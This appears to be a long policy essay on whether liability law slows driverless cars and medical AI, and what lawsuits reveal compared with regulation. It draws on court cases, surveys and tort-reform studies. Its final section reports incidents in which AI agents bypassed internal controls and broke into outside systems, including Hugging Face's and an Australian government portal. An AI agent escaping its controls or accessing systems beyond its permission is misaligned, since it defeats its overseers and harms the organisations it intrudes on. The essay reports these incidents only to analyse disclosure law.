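The Reason Foundation, which favours driverless cars, thinks the courts can manage with existing law. Missouri's House Bills 2069 and 2208 originally left liability law unchanged, but a committee's version assigned responsibility for both defects and negligent driving. In its April 2026 testimony, the foundation objected that nobody had shown existing rules to be inadequate. It argued that judges could adapt those rules case by case and that legislators could fix any real gaps that appeared. It added that driverless cars had already covered more than 200 million commercial miles under ordinary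 law.

That is good evidence that ordinary law does not stop a company like Waymo, but weaker evidence that the rules are adequate for everyone. Few cases have reached a verdict, so nobody knows how juries will treat a death caused by driverless software, and the mileage total would not include a company that gave up because it could not get insurance. If legislatures wait for courts to settle the law, early defendants pay for the lawsuits. But a statute written before those cases are decided could set bad rules, and Missouri's bill might have given lawyers new terms to dispute. Some legislatures elsewhere have chosen clarity anyway, including Britain's, which makes insurers pay victims first.

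Two insurance trade associations objected in early 2026 to a draft federal bill that would override state regulation of self-driving vehicles, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Insurers also worry about limited access to the cars' data, which they need to price the risk. Sharing that data would reduce uncertainty without limiting what injured people can recover.

### The adoption condition today

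With other costs equal, liability would block Waymo's cars only if the company's payment share were more than 3.1 times the human driver's, based on Teoh and colleagues' figures for all crashes (interval 2.5 to 4). Their figures for injury crashes raise that threshold to 5.3 (interval about 3 to 9). Comparing Waymo's count with their lower human rate, which is less favorable to Waymo, gives a threshold of 2.2.

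Robotaxis mostly compete with ride-hailing, whose American companies typically carry $1 million of insurance while a passenger is on board. That insurance already pays for much of the harm from ordinary injuries, and Waymo seems unlikely to pay for more than three times as large a share. A driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile, far more than any plausible difference in claims.

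Liability for deaths is the hardest to dismiss as an obstacle, because we don't know how much safer driverless cars must be to overcome it and private drivers pay so little for the deaths they cause. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven cars have 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At $9 million each, that comes to about 20 cents a mile, of which a driver with minimum insurance would pay a twentieth of a cent. If driverless cars had 80% fewer fatal crashes and their makers paid the full cost of every one, whoever was to blame, the makers would pay 4 cents a mile. At the human rate of fatal crashes, they would pay 20 cents.

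A robotaxi company can absorb a liability cost of 4 cents a mile, or 8 cents per paid mile when half its miles are empty, because it saves a driver's wage. A family that buys a driverless car has no wage to save, and at 12,000 miles a year the liability cost adds $480 a year, or nearly $6,000 over 12 years. The maker would have to collect most of that in the purchase price. Liability is therefore more likely to delay private driverless cars than robotaxis, and the delay is most likely for buyers who now carry the least insurance.

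## Is liability slowing medical AI?

A driverless car replaces its driver, but most medical AI advises a doctor who stays responsible for the patient. Liability can therefore affect both whether a hospital buys the software and whether a doctor follows its advice.

### With a doctor or alone

The strongest results are for doctors who use AI. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that reported its detection results in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, software picked out the riskiest scans for two readings and left the rest to one radiologist. Radiologists using the software detected 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, though some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial does not show that the software could work alone.

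Most evidence for AI working alone comes from written cases. In a 2025 Microsoft test, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% of 56 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors correctly diagnosed 20%, according to a commentary from CAFE, a legal news outlet. The gap is probably much smaller for easier cases, such as a sore throat.

Doctronic, an American medical chatbot company, compared its chatbot with human clinicians in 500 urgent care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the two reached the same diagnosis in four cases out of five. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. If the clinician and the chatbot both recommended an antibiotic that the patient didn't need, the case would count as a match.

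### Who answers for bad advice

An injured patient can sue the doctor for negligence, the hospital for its employees' mistakes or for choosing and running the software carelessly, and the software's maker for a defective product. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most American states the people providing the care remain liable when an AI tool goes wrong.

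Makers can use contracts to keep liability away from themselves. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama suit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, much as the maker of a Level 2 car is protected by having a driver supervise it. Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital that has agreed to one could end up paying even if the patient wins against the maker. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, targeted such clauses in October 2026.

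Courts have issued few rulings on liability for medical AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the AI company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Proving the maker's fault may also be hard. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that when nobody can explain how a system reached its conclusion, showing what caused the error is difficult.

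The doctor's legal position depends on whether the advice was right and whether the doctor took it.

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | The patient usually does well, and there is nothing to sue over | The patient may be injured, and the records show that the doctor dismissed a correct warning |
| AI is wrong | The patient may be injured, and the doctor can point to the AI's advice but may have to explain why nobody caught the mistake | The doctor prevents an injury, and no court ever hears of it |

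The last case is the main reason to keep a doctor involved, but doctors get no legal credit for it. Suppose software flags 100 scans and only ten show a real problem. A radiologist who dismisses even one of those ten can be sued, so the legally safe course is to order a follow-up for all 100 patients, which costs money and worries 90 healthy people.

### How jurors judge the doctor

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the idea on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg.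 The doctor accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them. The table gives the average ratings for three of the groups. A higher rating means a more reasonable decision, and so a lower risk of liability.

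| AI's advice and doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected for the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected for the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Neither experiment found that jurors punish a doctor for accepting unusual advice. In 2020 they rated that choice slightly better than giving the standard dose against the AI's advice, and in 2023 they saw no clear difference. They were hardest on doctors who departed from both the AI and standard care. The gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the first American survey to 0.71 in the second, so the pressure to agree with the AI may be weaker than the first experiment suggested. Changes in wording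 and recruitment could also explain the drop.

These ratings are of one invented case, without expert witnesses or jury deliberation. Tobia and colleagues also excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though the results held when those people were included. Since the hospital already had the AI in every version of the case, neither experiment shows whether a doctor would be safer from liability without it.

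Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues did include a version without AI when they asked more than 1,300 people to consider two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI had spotted the bleed, 73% did. The equivalent figure in the lung cancer case was 79%, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

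Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is always right. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A real defence lawyer would presumably present such figures, so the 73% may be too high for a well-argued case.

Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI had again caught a bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 53% blamed one who had read it both before and after, close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI. But the second reading uses up time that the software was supposed to save. Suppose a reading takes four minutes without AI and three with it.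 If the radiologist reads the scan without AI and then takes one minute to look again after seeing its result, the legally safer method takes five minutes.

A radiologist can still be better off with the software, because the 73% applies only to bleeds that the radiologist misses, and good software should make those rarer. If patients sue equally often either way, the radiologist loses fewer cases once the software prevents about 23% of misses, even if it flagged all the remaining ones. If a recorded warning made patients twice as likely to sue, the software would have to prevent about 61%. The calculation is rough because it treats each juror's opinion as a verdict, but it suggests that the penalty should deter hospitals only from buying software that helps little.

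### What doctors say and what they use

Doctors say that liability worries them. In a 2023 AMA survey of 1,081 doctors, 87% said that not being liable for an AI model's errors was important for adopting it, and 86% said the same of malpractice cover. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians' collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* lists these two concerns and data privacy as the top three barriers. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of surveys of colonoscopy staff, found that about 38% worried about who would be responsible for an AI's misdiagnosis, but the figure ranged from 12% to 85% across four small studies.

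By the 2024 survey, liability had dropped out of the AMA's top three conditions, which *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI* lists as a channel for feedback, data privacy and a good fit with electronic records. This is weak evidence of falling concern, because the third condition scored 84% and liability could have left the list by dropping only three or four points.

The share of doctors using AI professionally rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 81% in early 2026, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* and its earlier survey. This growth happened without a general liability shield, which the AMA was still requesting in November 2026. Doctors who say that protection from liability is essential may therefore use AI without it, much as doctors' reports of defensive medicine overstate how far the law changes what they do.

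However, the surveys count doctors as AI users even if they only ask a chatbot to summarise a paper. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) reports that the most common uses are summarising research and writing up notes, neither of which decides a patient's treatment. Doctors in the same survey ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI. Liability may have little effect on whether doctors use AI but more effect on what they use it for. But note-taking software is also cheap and its notes are easy to check, so doctors would probably have started with it even if nobody could sue them.

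Hospitals seem more cautious about systems that act without a doctor. Anderson told Newsweek that hospitals and the leading AI developers are in a standoff over who will be responsible for AI agents, and that hospitals are deeply concerned about using them where the risks are high. One concern is that agents could leave a hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records, which would worry a hospital even if it were sure of winning every lawsuit.

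### Utah waived the licensing rules and kept the lawsuits

Rules, payment and habit are also obstacles to medical AI. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so software that prescribes on its own needs an exemption before liability for its mistakes becomes an issue. The FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device and is considering whether AI needs a new framework. Hospitals also need to recover the cost. If software costs $5 a scan and no insurer pays extra for its use, it has to save at least $5 of staff time per scan.

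A pilot in Utah helps to separate liability from licensing. The state can waive its own rules for companies that want to test AI products, and in January 2026 it let Doctronic's chatbot renew clinicians' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) leaves injured users with every legal remedy they had before. Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices involved and report any lawsuits or harm to patients.

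Doctronic went ahead on those terms. By October the state had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on. For this use, then, licensing law was the obstacle, and companies accepted the threat of lawsuits once that obstacle was gone. The example is favourable, though, because most of the drugs are low-risk and a start-up has less to lose in court than a hospital.

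Doctronic's doctors were still checking every renewal seven months into the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The first doctor to review these renewals agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one looked, and at least one of the two thought 97% of these renewals were appropriate. So out of 100 requests, the AI would have approved about two that neither doctor would have. The AI turned down the other 28, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

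The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, called for its suspension in April. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the pilot's five-member oversight board included no doctors.

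Doctronic plans to let the AI renew prescriptions on its own in the next phase, with doctors checking a 10% sample. Until then, a doctor authorises each renewal and is the obvious person to sue, so the Utah programme has not yet tested how courts would treat an error that no doctor saw.

### Makers and insurers

Some makers of AI systems that work without a doctor offer to take on the liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics sells software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors. This makes commercial sense because its customers are often general clinics that can't check the result. If they were liable for errors, they might send patients to an eye specialist instead.

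Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI, and Fortune (2026) describes the policy as holding the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Anderson sees such policies as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of the liability. Insurance also replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. If one prescription renewal in a million led to a $1 million claim, the premium would be about $1 per renewal, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. There have been too few claims to know the real rate.

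Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Doctors' malpractice insurance is separate, so the clauses matter more to software companies and other businesses that deploy AI. Victims could still sue, but there may be no insurance money to compensate them. A large hospital group would then have to risk its own assets or avoid the product. A small start-up with almost no assets could carry on uninsured, and its victims would get little or no compensation.

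In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect doctors when AI harms patients despite being used as intended. It wants responsibility to fall on AI companies, and on hospitals or insurers that require a particular product, and AI companies to carry adequate insurance. This would shift the cost of liability to other parties. The danger is that doctors who aren't liable for following the software have less reason to look for its mistakes, and jurors already treat following it as the safer course.

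### When the machine becomes the standard of care

So far, liability has mostly encouraged keeping a doctor involved when AI is used. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) worry that it will eventually discourage this. They argue that once studies show software diagnoses better than people, malpractice law will require its use, because a careful hospital would not choose the less accurate method. Hospitals would then have little reason to pay for a human diagnosis as well. In the long run, demand for specialists such as radiologists "could shrink to near zero", and medical students who care about salaries would choose other fields. Eventually, too few people would have the skill to notice the software's mistakes.

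Their argument depends on whether the evidence shows that software works best alone or with a doctor. A trial such as MASAI would support a rule that hospitals must add software, since its benefit came from radiologists and software working together. Only evidence that software does better alone than with a doctor would make the doctor a legal liability. Suppose software alone missed five cancers in 10,000 scans, while software with radiologists missed seven because the radiologists sometimes wrongly overruled it. A patient whose cancer was missed in the second group could argue that the human check had caused the injury. The courts' reliance on custom would also delay the change while most hospitals kept their radiologists.

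In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors were concerned about losing skills (Pennic 2026, *AMA Survey*). Concern was greatest among those with ten years of practice or less. The survey measured concern, not actual skill loss, and most of these doctors were using AI.

Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by doctors. This would preserve doctors' expertise, but if the software did better alone, today's patients would get worse diagnoses. Having doctors check a sample, as Utah plans to do, would do less harm. If one prescription renewal in 1,000 were wrong, a 10% sample of 100,000 renewals would include about ten of the 100 errors, enough to reveal a common fault but perhaps not a rare one. Sampling would also keep only about a tenth as many doctors in practice. In radiology, that may be too little work to train the next generation, unless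 hospitals also have trainees read scans that the software has already cleared.

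## What do lawsuits reveal and prevent that a cap would give up?

Lawsuits can serve as a form of oversight. A doctor who checks a tenth of an AI system's prescription renewals may catch a fault in the system. A patient who sues may also catch it, though later and at greater cost, and unlike the doctor, the patient can ask a court to order the company to hand over its records. The prospect of paying for injuries gives companies and professionals a reason to take care, and discovery brings out information they would not have published. A cap on damages or a ban on suits might speed the adoption of safer machines, but some of that care and information would be lost.

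### Hospital injuries after damages caps

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compares hospital safety in those states with that in 26 states that adopted no cap in those years. It measures safety with 22 indicators that a US health agency developed to identify preventable harm, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery, from billing records. If an indicator rose by 20% in the states with new caps and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the caps would be roughly the difference.

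*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), which argues for changing California's cap, reports the main result of a 2020 draft, that the combined rate of preventable injuries rose by 16% after the caps. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. If the injury rate tracks the injuries that people sue over, payouts per injury fell by about 40%.

On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, a 2015 review of an earlier draft adds that safety declined gradually and deaths did not rise. The published article limits its claim to certain non-fatal events.

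It is a little surprising that doctors responded at all, since only about 2% of patients injured by negligence bring a claim, according to the Jotwell review, and a careless doctor seldom pays a higher premium. Hospitals may account for the result, because they pay for much of the staff and equipment that prevent these injuries and can be sued themselves. But only five states changed their laws, and Zabinski and Black concede that some other change in those states' health care could explain the figures.

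Other research is less clear. According to Needleman, a 2020 review of 37 studies by Mello and colleagues concluded that most found no significant link between liability risk and the quality of care. Needleman replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a link, and that the estimates in all but one of the tort reform studies pointed toward worse care when liability fell. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after caps, but some sign that care improves when the law raises the standard doctors must meet. A modest rise in non-fatal injuries after caps seems more likely than not, and there is little sign of extra deaths.

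### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Sixteen American states had adopted no-fault car insurance by 1975. Under these laws, each driver's insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the driver can sue the other driver only if the harm passes a threshold. Careless drivers therefore have less to fear from lawsuits.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes. The paper compares no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, and finds about 6% more road deaths under no-fault. Applied to the whole country, that increase would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year.

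When the analysis covered only the four-year window around each new law, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. Earlier studies had found more deaths, fewer deaths or no change, and the Jotwell review calls the evidence mixed after nearly a dozen attempts.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that road deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point increase in the share of drivers with insurance, because insured drivers take less care. That complicates the case for making human drivers carry more insurance, unless premiums rise enough after a crash to keep them careful.

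The 2% figure is less certain than the no-fault result. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, which at that rate should have raised deaths by about 5%, but the laws had no clear overall effect on deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law.

### Reforms that went with fewer deaths

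The strongest evidence for limiting lawsuits comes from Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), which covers accidental deaths other than road deaths, such as falls, poisonings and drownings, in every state from 1981 to 2000. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with 3.5% fewer of these deaths. Rubin and Shepherd estimate a total of about 24,000 fewer deaths over the period from all the reforms that had clear effects.

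Liability can lead to more deaths when it falls on people who reduce risk. Higher insurance costs can drive away doctors, and people buy less safety equipment when its price rises. In Truth on the Market's *New York Malpractice Reform* (2011), Rubin says deaths likely fell because more doctors were available. The 2007 paper cites a finding that reforms directly limiting malpractice awards raised the growth in the number of emergency doctors by about 11.5%.

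Rubin and Shepherd found the opposite overall effect for cars. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), they estimate that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

| Reform | Other accidental deaths | Road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on punitive damages | No clear change | Fewer |
| Stricter proof required for punitive damages | 2.6% fewer | More |
| Limits on product liability | 3.8% fewer | Fewer |
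| Deducting the victim's own insurance payments from the award | 4.7% more | Fewer |
| Limits on joint and several liability | No clear change | More |
| All reforms together | About 24,000 fewer | About 7,500 more |

It is hard to see why requiring stricter proof for punitive damages would reduce drowning deaths but increase road deaths. Such reversals suggest that many of the estimates reflect other differences between states. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state its own trend over time, most of the helpful effects disappeared, leaving a weak helpful effect for caps on pain-and-suffering damages and a harmful effect for deducting insurance payments from awards.

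The total also changed a lot between versions. The draft's figure was 14,222 fewer deaths, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), an attack by an advocacy group that opposes limits on suits. The findings are good evidence that cutting liability can sometimes save lives, but 24,000 is not a reliable count of how many.

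### Who can prevent the injury

Whether reducing liability raises or lowers accidents depends largely on who controls the danger. A driver controls how carefully they drive, and a hospital controls whether a surgical team counts its sponges. Reducing their liability makes them less careful, while the people who lose the right to sue can do little to protect themselves. Owners of old aircraft could protect themselves, and their accidents fell once they lost the right to sue.

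Weaker incentives for care could also explain the harm from deducting insurance payments from damages. Suppose someone suffers a $50,000 injury and their health insurer pays $40,000. With the deduction, the injurer owes only $10,000, so has less reason to take care. The victim still ends up with $50,000, so has no new reason to take care either.

People who ride in driverless cars, or whose scans an AI system reads, are in much the same position as hospital patients. A cap on liability would probably make the makers of these systems less careful. But it might also put more of the safer machines into use, as limits on malpractice suits seem to have increased the number of doctors.

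Whether the added use under a cap outweighs the lost safety depends on how much safer the machine is than a person. Suppose a cap raised the machine's accident rate by 16%, the figure for hospital injuries. A machine that is five times safer than a person would then prevent 77% of human accidents instead of 80%, and 4% more use would make up the difference. A machine only 20% safer would prevent 7% instead of 20%, and people would have to use it almost three times as much to make up the difference. A cap therefore risks little total safety when the machine is already much safer than people, though liability is also least likely to block such a machine. The calculation leaves out the compensation that victims would lose in either case.

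### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

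Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case depended partly on the car's record of the crash. Within minutes of the impact, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. The police asked Tesla for the car's data but never received that file, and Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find it. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered traces of the file from the car's computer. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. It denied hiding it.

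The plaintiffs' experts said the data showed that the car's map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. The car had kept steering anyway, without an urgent warning to take over. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator was overriding the car's speed control, and said no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the name Autopilot misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

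In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, responsible for the rest. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Total compensatory damages, before the split of fault, were about $129 million.

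In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups object that the verdict creates a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. In 1932 a court rejected much the same objection from the owner of the tugs without radios.

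The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they ask the court to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, but $387 million if based on the full amount, which would require no cut.

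The public learned from the trial that the car had collected a detailed record of the crash and that Tesla had it all along. Other plaintiffs now know to ask for the same kind of record, and Electrek (2026) reports that dozens of similar cases are under way.

A cap could have kept the file hidden without barring anyone from suing. If the law had limited the two claims to $3 million together, Tesla's third would have been $1 million, and a lawyer working for 40% of that would have earned $400,000 for a case that lasted years and needed expert engineers. Few lawyers would have taken it. A limit on punitive damages alone would have left $42.6 million at stake, more than enough to attract a lawyer.

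### The General Motors ignition switch

A regulator can demand a company's files without a lawsuit, but it has to know what to look for. In 2007 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, proposed investigating why airbags in some Chevrolet Cobalts had failed to inflate. The agency saw no clear trend in its data and did not investigate.

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power and slid into the path of another car. The ignition switch had slipped out of the "run" position, which shuts off the engine and disables the airbags. Her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for them bought a replacement switch, took it apart and found that it was harder to turn than the one in her car, although both had the same part number.

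A GM engineer had approved the change in 2006 without giving the part a new number. In 2013 he testified that he knew of no change. Because the part number stayed the same, GM's investigators could not work out for years why newer Cobalts did not have the problem. They learned the reason from the Meltons' expert. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

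The regulator was looking for patterns across millions of cars, and a few dozen odd crashes did not stand out. The Meltons wanted to know why one car had failed, and their lawyer was prepared to pay someone to take it apart.

### What lawsuits leave hidden

GM settled with the Meltons on confidential terms in September 2013, five months before the recall. It had also quietly settled earlier claims over Cobalt crashes. The public learned the details partly because the Meltons' lawyer wrote to the regulator after the first recall to complain that it covered too few cars, and GM widened the recall within days. A plaintiff who has agreed to keep quiet may not be able to send such a letter.

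Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in Benavides v. Tesla, according to Electrek. If it had paid, there would have been no trial. In 2024, just before another trial, Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum with the family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 Autopilot crash. A company has reason to pay more to keep evidence from becoming public when it would help many other plaintiffs, so the cases that matter most to the public may be the most likely to settle.

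Companies can also resist discovery. In another Florida suit over a death, a family asked the court to end the case in its favour because, the family said, Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The dispute shows how much discovery depends on a judge's willingness to punish delay.

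Fear of discovery changes what companies write down and keep. Peterman described aircraft makers destroying old records, and a 2008 GM presentation advised employees to avoid 69 words in their reports, including "defect". An engineer who cannot call a problem a defect may find it harder to persuade a manager to fix it, so the threat of lawsuits can slow the spread of bad news inside a company. In the Key Largo case, however, the car created the file automatically. Automatic logging leaves less room for this kind of caution, provided the maker has to keep the logs.

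### Lawsuits or regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after an injury, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. But this advantage is smaller than it sounds, since Rubin and Shepherd cite estimates that legal costs and fees take up to 54% of what the American liability system spends.

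Regulation works better than lawsuits when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose only its $10 million in assets, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Regulation also works better when the company would probably escape a suit because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.

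| | Cars | Medical devices | Most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risks best | The maker, from its cars' data | The maker, though regulators study high-risk devices before sale | The developer, by a wide margin |
| Could the firm pay? | Large makers usually could | Large makers usually could, small ones may go bankrupt | Not for the worst accidents |
| Would victims sue? | Often, if the injury is serious | Less often, since patients may not know that a device failed | Seldom, if the harm is diffuse or hard to trace |
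| What would remain without suits | Crash reports, recalls, investigations | Approval, recalls, accident reports | Narrow reporting laws and voluntary disclosure |

Liability works best for cars, because a crash is obvious, the car records it and the maker can usually pay. Regulators would still collect crash reports if Congress barred suits, but companies write those reports themselves, and the reports revealed neither the Key Largo file nor the redesigned switch.

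Medical devices need more regulation because a patient whose implant fails may blame their own body. Lawsuits still help, since devices launched after litigation had fewer accident reports than earlier ones. The public record is a weak substitute for lawsuits when the regulator can keep millions of accident reports out of it, as the FDA did until 2019.

The criteria conflict for advanced AI models. Developers know far more than any government about how their models behave, which favours liability. But an accident could cost more than the developer is worth, and the most informative failures may injure nobody, so nobody could sue. Reporting rules would have to reveal those failures instead.

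### AI incidents that companies did not have to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. State officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research institute GovAI.

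Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that no such breakout had clearly met the state definition by the end of November. Laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition. No federal law fills the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless the behaviour exposes data, harms someone or affects investors. California also requires smaller developers to report, but it can fine only those with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

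Companies can be slow to disclose incidents when they choose what to disclose. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

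OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably doesn't meet the legal definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed.

Lawsuits did not reveal any of this either. GovAI says that the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and the firms that agents had broken into. Barring suits against AI developers would therefore take away little of the information that people now receive, but it would remove the possibility of forcing out more. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI says the limited scope left important questions unanswered. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand the agents' logs and question the engineers under oath.

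Such a suit would face obstacles, so liability for these incidents is weak even without a shield. The main federal computer crime law requires proof that someone intended the intrusion, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

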